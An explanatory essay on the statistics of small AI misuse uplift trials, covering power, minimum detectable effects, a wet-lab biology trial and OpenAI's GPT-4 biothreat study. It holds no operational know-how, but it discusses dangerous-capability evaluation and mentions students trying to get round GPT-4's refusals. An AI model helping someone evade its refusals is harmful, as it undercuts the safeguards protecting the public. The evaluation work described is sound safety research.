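# Statistical power and tail effects in small trials of AI misuse

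## What a misuse trial measures and how to read its statistics

An uplift trial is an experiment in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI model, leave others with only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do at the same task. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from adding the model to the tools they would otherwise use. Since about 2023, AI developers and research institutes have run such trials to find out whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer networks. Participants write plans, answer questions or do harmless laboratory work as stand-ins for real misuse. Developers and governments use the results to help decide which models to release and with what safeguards.

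Most of these trials are small, and people disagree about what the same results show. Some conclude that AI adds little. Others think the trials are too small to show anything either way, and a third group objects that an average over ordinary participants is the wrong thing to measure. Much of the dispute is about a few statistical ideas that are easy to misread.

### Why test people at all

A benchmark is a cheaper way to examine a model than a trial. It is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers give the model and mark. By early 2025, models were doing very well on biology benchmarks. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But nobody knew how far a beginner could turn a model's knowledge into laboratory work.

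A benchmark score could underestimate or overestimate how much a model would help a novice in practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out that most benchmark studies test a single question and a single reply, whereas a person can talk to several models for hours, troubleshoot and refine a plan, which would make the score too low. The score could also be too high, because experts write the questions in technical language and a beginner may not know what to ask. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) add that novices may fail to recognise a wrong answer, and that no written test measures the manual skill laboratory work requires.

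Comparing the model with the internet matters as much as testing it with people. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) starts from the fact that models can be made to produce information relevant to biological threats. Search engines can produce it too, so an evaluator can't tell from a dangerous-looking answer what the model added. The only way to find out is to watch similar people work without the model.

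### How a trial runs

The people that misuse researchers worry about will not volunteer for a trial, so researchers recruit substitutes. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run uplift studies. The practitioners described using students, professionals or domain experts in place of attackers, whose motives and constraints differ. Each team also draws its own line between novice and expert. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. It set a minimum level of training as well as a maximum. In three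 of the four fields, a participant needed at least one college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The team reasoned that people need some training to act on a model's guidance, but that those with a lot of training do not need the guidance.

Participants are then randomly assigned to groups called arms, usually an AI arm and an internet-only arm. Because assignment is random, talent, motivation and earlier experience with chatbots differ between the arms only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, and the study staff could not see the assignment list.

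Participants in the AI arm can use the model and the internet, while those in the control arm can use the internet without AI. Keeping AI out of the control arm is hard because search engines now show AI summaries. Hong and colleagues issued laptops and blocked AI tools on both the device and the network. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects more cheating than in a drug trial, where control patients cannot easily get the drug. Teams also have to choose which version of the model to test. OpenAI gave its expert participants a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while its students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

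The task in a misuse trial is a proxy for real misuse. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams wrote operational plans over seven weeks. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab (a laboratory for hands-on biology) tried a routine exercise in modifying bacteria. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned, participants worked through cybersecurity challenges. Each proxy covers one route among many, so even if AI does not help along that route, it may still help along another.

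Graders then score the work without knowing which arm it came from. To keep the arms hidden, the facilitators in the study by Gupta and colleagues removed phrases from the plans in which participants revealed that a model had told them something. Hong and colleagues had couriers mix the samples from both arms before anyone tested them. Participants always know whether they are talking to an AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they work and how much they trust the answers. When experts do the scoring, their scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the work. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in the work rather than from the grader.

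Last, the researchers compare the arms, either by mean score or by the share of people who succeeded. It is good practice to count everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. Of the 153 participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not having completed the work. Leaving them out could have undone the balance that randomisation created, since people who give up on a hard task with AI may differ from those who give up without it. The team also publicly registered its main outcome before the trial began, so that nobody could pick a more favourable one afterwards.

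Some trials instead use a crossover design, in which each person works both with and without AI and serves as their own comparison. Zhang and colleagues had ten of their participants alternate between the two conditions from task to task.

The table lists the main trials. One of them, a 2025 trial that Anthropic ran before releasing its Claude 4 models, has no publication of its own among those above. Gupta and colleagues include it in their survey of earlier work.

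| Trial | Year | Participants | Population | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 2024 | 15 teams | Researchers with mixed backgrounds, playing attackers | Written plan, experts' scores from 1 to 9 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 100 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Written answers, experts' scores from 1 to 10 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 2025 | 8–10 per condition | Novices | Planning task |
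| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 2025 | 10 | Staff with no wet-lab experience | Wet lab, stages completed |
| Hong and colleagues | 2026 | 153 | Novices, mostly undergraduates | Wet lab, pass or fail on five tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 57 | Biology novices, 47 of them with a STEM background | Accuracy on benchmark questions and coding tasks |
| RAND (cyber) | 2026 | 157 | Stand-ins for lower-skilled attackers | Cybersecurity challenges |
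| Gupta and colleagues | 2026 | 527 | Non-experts with limited coursework | Written plan, experts' scores |

The total number of participants makes these trials look somewhat stronger than they are, because researchers split participants between arms and often again by field or skill level. OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, with 25 experts and 25 students in each arm. The Amazon study had 527, with 35 to 49 per group in each field.

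### One invented trial

In an imaginary trial of that common size, 50 novices each spend a day on a planning task, 25 with AI and 25 with only the internet. Blinded graders mark the plans from 0 to 100. The AI arm averages 58 points and the internet arm 50. The standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores between people, is 20 points in both arms.

The researchers want to know the average treatment effect, which is the mean score if everyone had AI minus the mean score if no one did. They cannot observe it directly, since each person works in only one of the two conditions, but randomisation lets them estimate it from the difference in mean scores between the arms, here 8 points, or 0.4 SD. This estimates the effect of *having access* to AI, because people in the AI arm may ignore the model. The estimate can also be negative, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized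 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes "treatment effect" from "uplift", which presumes an improvement.

Even if AI changed nobody's score, one arm would by chance have slightly better people. The standard error is the typical size of a gap due to chance alone. It equals the SD times √(2/n), where n is the number of people per arm. With an SD of 20 points and 25 people per arm, the standard error is 20 × √(2/25), or about 5.7 points. The observed gap of 8 points is 1.4 times the standard error.

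The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect, and here it is about 0.08. People often misread it as the chance that AI has no effect, which a p-value does not measure. Researchers fix a threshold beforehand, called the significance level and commonly set at 5%, and call a result statistically significant if the p-value falls below it. This result is therefore not significant. The 0.08 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for AI making people perform worse, doubles it to 0.16.

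Teams that run many tests need a stricter threshold, because at the 5% level an average of one test in twenty will give a false positive when there is no real effect. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Both OpenAI and Gupta and colleagues used it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends p-values below 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents.

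A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of effects that the data leave plausible. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from about −3 points, a slight decrease with AI, to +19 points, an increase of almost a full standard deviation. A 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, contains the true effect with 95% probability, given the data and a stated assumption about which effects were likely beforehand.

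Many trials record success or failure instead of a score. Suppose that 10 of the 25 people with AI produce a workable plan, and 5 of the 25 without it do. The base rate, the share who succeed without AI, is 20%. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, or 40% / 20% = 2.0. The odds ratio divides the odds of success instead. The odds are 10 to 15 with AI and 5 to 20 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.7. Reading this as "2.7 times as likely to succeed" overstates the effect. The two measures agree closely only when success is rare. If 2 of 25 people succeed with AI and 1 of 25 without it, the risk ratio is still 2.0 and the odds ratio is 2.1. If those counts are 20 and 10, the risk ratio is unchanged but the odds ratio is 6.

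Although the success rate doubles in this version of the trial, the one-sided p-value is 0.11 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.8 to 5.

Statistical significance doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. Gupta and colleagues required both a significant difference and an increase of at least 10% of the scale's range, which is 10 points on a 100-point scale. The invented trial would meet neither requirement.

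### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial gives a significant result when a real effect of a stated size exists. A trial has more power to detect large effects than small ones. Researchers therefore often calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the trial would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

The formula follows from the standard error. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.645 standard errors, the point that luck alone passes 5% of the time. If the true effect sat exactly at that point, half of all trials would land below it and miss. To bring the misses down to 20%, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. Adding the two gives

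**minimum detectable effect = (z for significance + z for power) × SD × √(2/n)**

where the z values are those two distances and n is again the number of people per arm. With 25 per arm:

(1.645 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/25) = 2.49 × 0.283 × SD ≈ 0.70 SD

In the invented trial, an effect of 0.70 SD is 14 points out of 100. This is a large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, it lifts the average person with AI above about three quarters of the people without it. A trial of this size would usually miss smaller effects. If AI truly added 8 points, the trial would produce a significant result only about 41% of the time, and if it added 4 points, about 17% of the time.

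A two-sided test at the 5% level raises the minimum detectable effect to 0.79 SD, and a two-sided threshold of 0.005 raises it to just over 1 SD. The minimum detectable effect shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many participants. Measured in points, it is also proportional to the SD. If a mixed group of participants or inconsistent graders spread out the scores, AI has to add proportionally more points for the trial to detect its effect.

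For pass-or-fail outcomes, researchers also have to guess the base rate in advance. Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which required about 75 people per arm for 90% power. A lower base rate with the same risk ratio produces fewer successes and reduces power.

The most common phrase in reports of these trials, "no significant difference", means that the p-value did not fall below the significance threshold. It does not establish that AI makes no difference. The invented trial found no significant difference, but its observed gap of 8 points fits an AI that adds 16 points just as well as one that adds nothing. Even if both arms had averaged exactly 50 points, the 95% interval would have extended 11 points either way, more than half a standard deviation. To show that AI makes no difference worth worrying about, researchers have to state beforehand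 how large a difference would worry them, then show that the whole interval lies below it. With a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, that would take nearly 200 people per arm, even if the two averages were exactly equal.

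## The case that these trials show AI adds little

People who find the trials reassuring can accept that AI makes some difference. They argue that the fear of AI-assisted novices rested largely on benchmark scores, which suggested that a chatbot could stand in for an expert in the laboratory. But in practice, beginners with access to the models completed the task about as often as people with only a search engine. A null result from a trial of this size is weak evidence about small effects but fairly good evidence against very large ones, which were the main worry.

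The argument relies mostly on the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues. The few earlier wet-lab studies were short or had at most ten participants.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the trial for Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. Of the 153 participants, 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

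Participants worked on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first, a warm-up, was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA into two small rings called plasmids (molecular cloning), and getting cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself (virus production). The fifth task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The team chose unrelated, low-risk materials for the different tasks so that nobody would produce anything dangerous by completing them.

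Staff gave participants goals but no instructions beyond safety training. They had to find a protocol, work out what the equipment was for and pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once.

Some features of the design gave AI a good chance to show an effect. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result. Participants in the AI arm could switch freely among the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before random assignment. The laboratory was fully equipped, so neither arm had to buy materials or set it up. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's summary for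 general readers, adds that the virus in the trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. A defender of the reassuring view can argue that if AI did not get more novices through this version of the work, it is unlikely to get many through a harder version in a garage.

The measurements were also unusually solid for this field. Most of the assessment relied on cell counters, DNA sequencing and similar tools, whereas planning trials depend on experts' opinions. The staff who assessed the samples, the statistician and the analysts were all blinded. The team registered its main outcome and its full analysis plan before anyone could see results by arm.

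The team changed two details of the trial before unblinding, so it could not have chosen the changes to favour one arm. After the sessions ended, it lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received only small volumes of DNA. It also replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, because so few people had succeeded. Four people in the internet arm admitted to using AI, none of them in more than a quarter of sessions, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

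### What happened

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, which was the primary outcome. The table gives the full results, with p-values from one-sided tests for an improvement.

| Task | AI arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
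| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, though the evidence is only suggestive. The difference in success rates just missed significance among all participants. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without (p = 0.025). The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The team did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each one measures a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks that were secondary outcomes would have set the threshold at 0.0125, and the difference in success rates would not have been significant in either analysis.

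Partial progress also hints that AI helped. The team divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm got at least that far. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the steps, all except the final step of molecular cloning. A statistical model of these data put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. But leading at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. If slightly more persistent people happened to be assigned to one arm, that arm could lead at nearly every step even if AI made no difference.

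All of this is compatible with the view that AI adds little. AI probably helped novices get started and get further, but it did not increase the number who finished, and someone who fails at even one core task has not made a virus. Hong and colleagues are less sure of that inference. They point out that people who have reached the later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually, and the trial stopped after eight weeks.

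The trial also produced evidence about why the models stopped helping. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The team suggests that video may convey handling skills better than text does. Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the AI arm lowered their estimates of how much the models were helping them, while those in the internet arm, who could not try the models, raised their estimates of how much the models would have helped them.

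In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices would struggle to spot such errors, which fits the results the article gives from a written test of virology troubleshooting. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, while novices with AI help scored 28%. Less reassuringly, both scores were higher than the 22% that leading experts had averaged on the portions they took.

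### What the pooled estimate rules out

The comparison of the core sequence is very imprecise because there were only nine completions in total, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. After seeing the results, they therefore fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are similar but not identical, so it pulls each task's estimate towards a common average, most strongly where there are few successes. It also allows for some participants being better than others at every task. Versions of the model that included individual skill predicted held-out data much better than versions without it.

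For the core sequence, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. The raw ratio was 0.79. The model's estimate is above 1 because it also uses results from the five individual tasks, and the AI arm did better on four of them.

The team then used the model to predict AI's effect on a "typical" reverse-genetics task that was not in the trial. That gives the number people usually quote, a risk ratio of **1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62**. The probability of some benefit is 86%. (The upper end of the conventional interval for the raw core-sequence ratio is also 2.62. This is a coincidence.)

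The upper bound best supports the case that AI adds little. If the statistical model is right, there is only about a 2.5% chance that mid-2025 AI multiplied the average novice's success on such a task by more than 2.62. An AI that turned most beginners into competent virologists would have had a far larger effect. Before the trial, nobody could point to data from a physical laboratory that ruled out an effect that large.

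But the bound still leaves room for more than a doubling. The interval for the core sequence extends to 2.35. Since 6.6% of participants succeeded without AI, an effect that large would mean 15.5% succeeding with it, or about twelve people in an arm of this size instead of five. The central estimate fits the claim that AI adds little, but the interval is too wide to establish it.

The figure of 2.62 also applies to only one task, and making a real pathogen takes many, including some that the trial left out, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. If the stages of a project were independent, their risk ratios would multiply, and five stages at 1.42 each would give a combined ratio of 5.8. This overstates the effect, because some people are better at all the stages, so the stages are not independent. Even so, the effect over a whole project could exceed the limit for a single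 task.

The prediction for an unseen task also has a technical weakness. It depends on an estimate of how much AI's effect varies from task to task, and that estimate comes from only five tasks. As a result, the width of the interval depends partly on the team's starting assumptions. The team deliberately kept these vague, and the pooled estimate was similar in the other versions of the model they tried. This is somewhat reassuring, although all the versions used the same five tasks.

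Finally, the estimate is an average for novices like these using general-purpose chatbots from one summer. It sets no upper limit on how much AI could help an exceptional participant, an expert, or someone with specialised software built on a model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk.

### Why a null result can still change minds

A trial's result is informative if people expected a different one. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were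 6.6% and 5.2%.

Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups are small and none of the differences between them is statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that virologists are bad at predicting such trials. The forecasts do show how little agreement there was about what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

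The median forecasts were 27% success with AI and 12% without, a difference of 15 percentage points. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −9.9 to +6.9, so the trial contradicts the forecasts on that measure. But the forecasts also imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the interval for the raw ratio and both intervals from the Bayesian model. The virologists' figures of 40% and 30% give a ratio of 1.33, almost exactly the model's estimate for the core sequence. Much of the surprise was therefore about how hard the tasks are, with or without AI, and there is weaker evidence that AI multiplies success by less than people thought.

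A rough calculation shows how much the main result should change someone's estimate of AI's effect. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them in the AI arm. If AI makes no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either arm, and the probability that exactly four would come from the AI arm is 24%. If AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, about 70% of the people who finish should come from the AI arm, and the probability of exactly four falls to 8%. If AI multiplies the success rate by five, the probability is 0.7%.

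So the result is about 33 times as likely if AI has no effect as it is under a fivefold effect, but only about 3 times as likely as under the forecasters' 2.25. Someone who began with even odds between no effect and a fivefold effect should end up about 97% confident in no effect, but only 76% confident if the alternative was a ratio of 2.25. This calculation leaves out the individual tasks, where AI did somewhat better, so it overstates the case that AI adds little. But that case is partly right, because a null result from a small trial can nearly rule out a very large effect, even though it is only weak evidence against a moderate one.

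The forecasters revised their views of the danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

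A fall of a third or more is a real change for such a serious risk. But most respondents did not lower their estimates. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain all of the shift. The question covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and an outbreak of either kind depends on many things besides the skill of novices.

The same survey gives a better argument that these trials matter for decisions. When respondents considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the internet arm complete the core tasks, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If that result would raise informed people's estimates that much, a null result ought to lower them somewhat.

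Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who worked on it while at METR, argues along these lines in an essay for METR. He calls the result very informative, partly because it led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. He also values the baseline the trial established. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work, so even a large measured effect would have been hard to interpret. If a later trial finds that AI adds, for example, 15 percentage points, that result will be easier to interpret.

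Righetti does not think a better alternative is available. Companies could once cite models' below-expert scores on biology benchmarks as a sign of low risk, but they no longer can, because models now beat experts on most of these tests. Since a long trial can't be completed in the days or few weeks between the end of a model's training and its release, he proposes running trials about every six months, outside the release cycle, and using them to check what results on the quicker benchmarks mean. He accepts that this works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release and a few months of elevated risk are tolerable.

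Righetti still thinks developers should build safeguards before any trial shows a need for them. A trial measures both what a model can do and how well its participants use it, so it may underestimate what more practised users could achieve. In this trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to a model, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. Righetti also told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded at all. That is a fair warning, though more than half of those who finished did so without AI. In the same article, Torres concludes that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background.

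### How long the result stays good

The strongest objection to the reassuring view is that it may soon be out of date. The trial tested the models of summer 2025. Its result could hold for years if novices failed because laboratory work takes manual skill, since better models might not help much with that. But if they failed because the models gave them wrong answers, the result could stop holding as soon as the answers improved.

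In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, tried to find out which it was. They reviewed the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on molecular cloning, the one task on which the AI arm did worse. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. A good model should be able to help with these choices, which require no manual skill.

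This choice had not looked like the problem in the original analysis. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and the original team recorded 56 as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task. On those numbers, about four in five people with the right materials failed in the lab, which looks like strong evidence that a lack of manual skill was a barrier.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, with the correct ones among them, and had then used the wrong ones. They recounted, going by what each person actually used in their last attempt:

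| Stage of the cloning task (AI arm) | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the correct pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | not counted separately | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

By this count, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials but did not complete the task had plans that could not have worked. Only 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, whereas the original coding implied 21%.

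This is good evidence that lack of manual skill did not explain all the failures. But the 41% is an upper limit. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway, and that those who chose correctly were perhaps more careful in general. A count of failures in the AI arm also cannot show that AI caused them, because people working from the internet alone had to make the same choice. Hong and colleagues found that the AI arm submitted its first requests sooner than the internet arm but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate, so the models may have made people faster but no more accurate.

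By a rough estimate, correct advice on this one choice could have turned the AI arm's apparent disadvantage into a substantial benefit. If all 60 people had started bench work with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the AI arm, against 18% of the internet arm, which gives a risk ratio of about 1.75 instead of the observed 0.85. The ratio would still be below 2.62, but it could be higher if better models also helped the 17 people who never requested materials, or improved people's bench work.

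Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much less well, which matters a great deal when users are novices. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Torres has also noticed that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find a similar pattern across dual-use biology tests, with recent gains concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

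Defenders of the reassuring view answer that all of this is again evidence about models, not about people. Benchmark scores also looked alarming in early 2025, but the novices then did no better on the main outcome. Anthropic's findings with its newer Mythos and Opus models, as reported by Hindustan Times, offer some support for caution. Experts with PhDs worked faster and wrote better protocols with the models than with the internet alone, but every protocol still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail.

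The answer is a reason not to assume that uplift has risen, but it does not justify continuing to rely on the 2025 number, because the transcripts show a specific cause of failure that later models have at least partly removed. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed again after the trial expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat with newer models, rising to 11% by 2030. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

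## The case that the trials are too small to show anything either way

A null result counts against an effect only if the trial would probably have detected that effect. Critics of misuse trials argue that most of them would not have, so their null results mainly reflect how few people took part. Even with 153 participants, Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. A non-significant result therefore had about a 64% chance of occurring if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if AI had no effect. Without the actual counts, a non-significant result favors no effect over a doubling by a factor of only about 1.5.

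Medical researchers know this problem well. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* reanalysed 113 outcomes that clinical trials had reported as non-significant. For 23 of them, the treatment had a more than 90% probability of being better than the control. *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery* recommends calling a result inconclusive when the data are too imprecise to show whether an important difference exists. On this view, most misuse trials are inconclusive, and it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of safety.

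The argument applies equally to hints that AI did help. If chance can easily hide a real effect in a trial of this size, it can also produce a gap between groups when there is no effect, though some critics accept only that it can hide one.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The best-known example is the study that OpenAI published in January 2024 on GPT-4, its most powerful model at the time. OpenAI believed it was the largest study yet to test with human participants how AI affects access to information about biological threats. The participants were 50 experts, who were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Each arm had 25 people from each group.

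Each person worked alone on five research tasks, in random order, during a supervised session of up to five hours. The tasks covered five stages of creating a biological threat, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task involved a different process and biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Experts used a rubric to score the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also measured how long people took and how difficult they found each task.

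Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI cautions that the completeness gains may partly reflect how much people wrote down, because language models produce long answers. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 made no clear difference to time or difficulty. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests.

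OpenAI also counted the people who scored 8 or more for accuracy on each task, its threshold for increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. OpenAI used Barnard's exact test, which usually has slightly more power than Fisher's, to compare the counts and again found no significant differences.

Such small counts can establish little. On the formulation task, for example, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored 8 or more, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33, and the one-sided p-value from Barnard's test is about 0.12. If GPT-4 really raised the share of experts reaching the threshold from 4% to 16%, OpenAI would have needed about 75 experts per arm, three times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

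A threshold of 7 gave similar results. Thresholds of 9 and 10 were of little use, because very few people reached them on any task except ideation. OpenAI then counted the tasks on which each person reached the threshold. For experts, it described the effect of GPT-4 on this total as moderately large but still not significant, which is a common outcome when a trial has low power.

OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect "only very large effect sizes". Cost and time had limited the number of participants, as had the risk of teaching more people about creating biological threats. But OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift", and the press repeated the reassuring part. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called this good news, "sort of". The statistics do not support "at most", because the true gain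 could be larger than the non-significant 0.88 points observed.

### What the correction does

OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons. The finding of no significant difference therefore depended on the Bonferroni correction. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identifies this as the core objection in the public criticism of the study.

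OpenAI ran 50 separate tests, one for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups (experts and students). If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of a false positive across several tests, and *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the method, explains why. With five tests at the 5% level, the chance of any false positive can't exceed the sum of the five separate chances, which is 25%. At the corrected level of 1%, the sum is 5%. This limit holds however the tests are related, which makes the method safe but often stricter than necessary. If five tests always gave the same answer, they would amount to one test, and the correction would unnecessarily cut its false-positive rate to 1%.

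The cost is a loss of power. The table shows what happens with 25 people per arm, one-sided tests and 80% power.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive without correction (independent tests) | Corrected significance level | Minimum detectable effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.70 SD |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 0.90 SD |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 0.97 SD |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 1.11 SD |

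OpenAI does not say what number it divided by. If it was 50, GPT-4 would have had to raise scores on a task by more than a full standard deviation for the company to be likely to detect the effect.

### Whether OpenAI should have corrected

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. He accepts the correction for "fishing expeditions", in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. But the obvious question in OpenAI's study, from the start, was whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus would have combined the accuracy scores and run a single t-test, the usual test for comparing two means. OpenAI reports in a footnote that this test gives a significant result.

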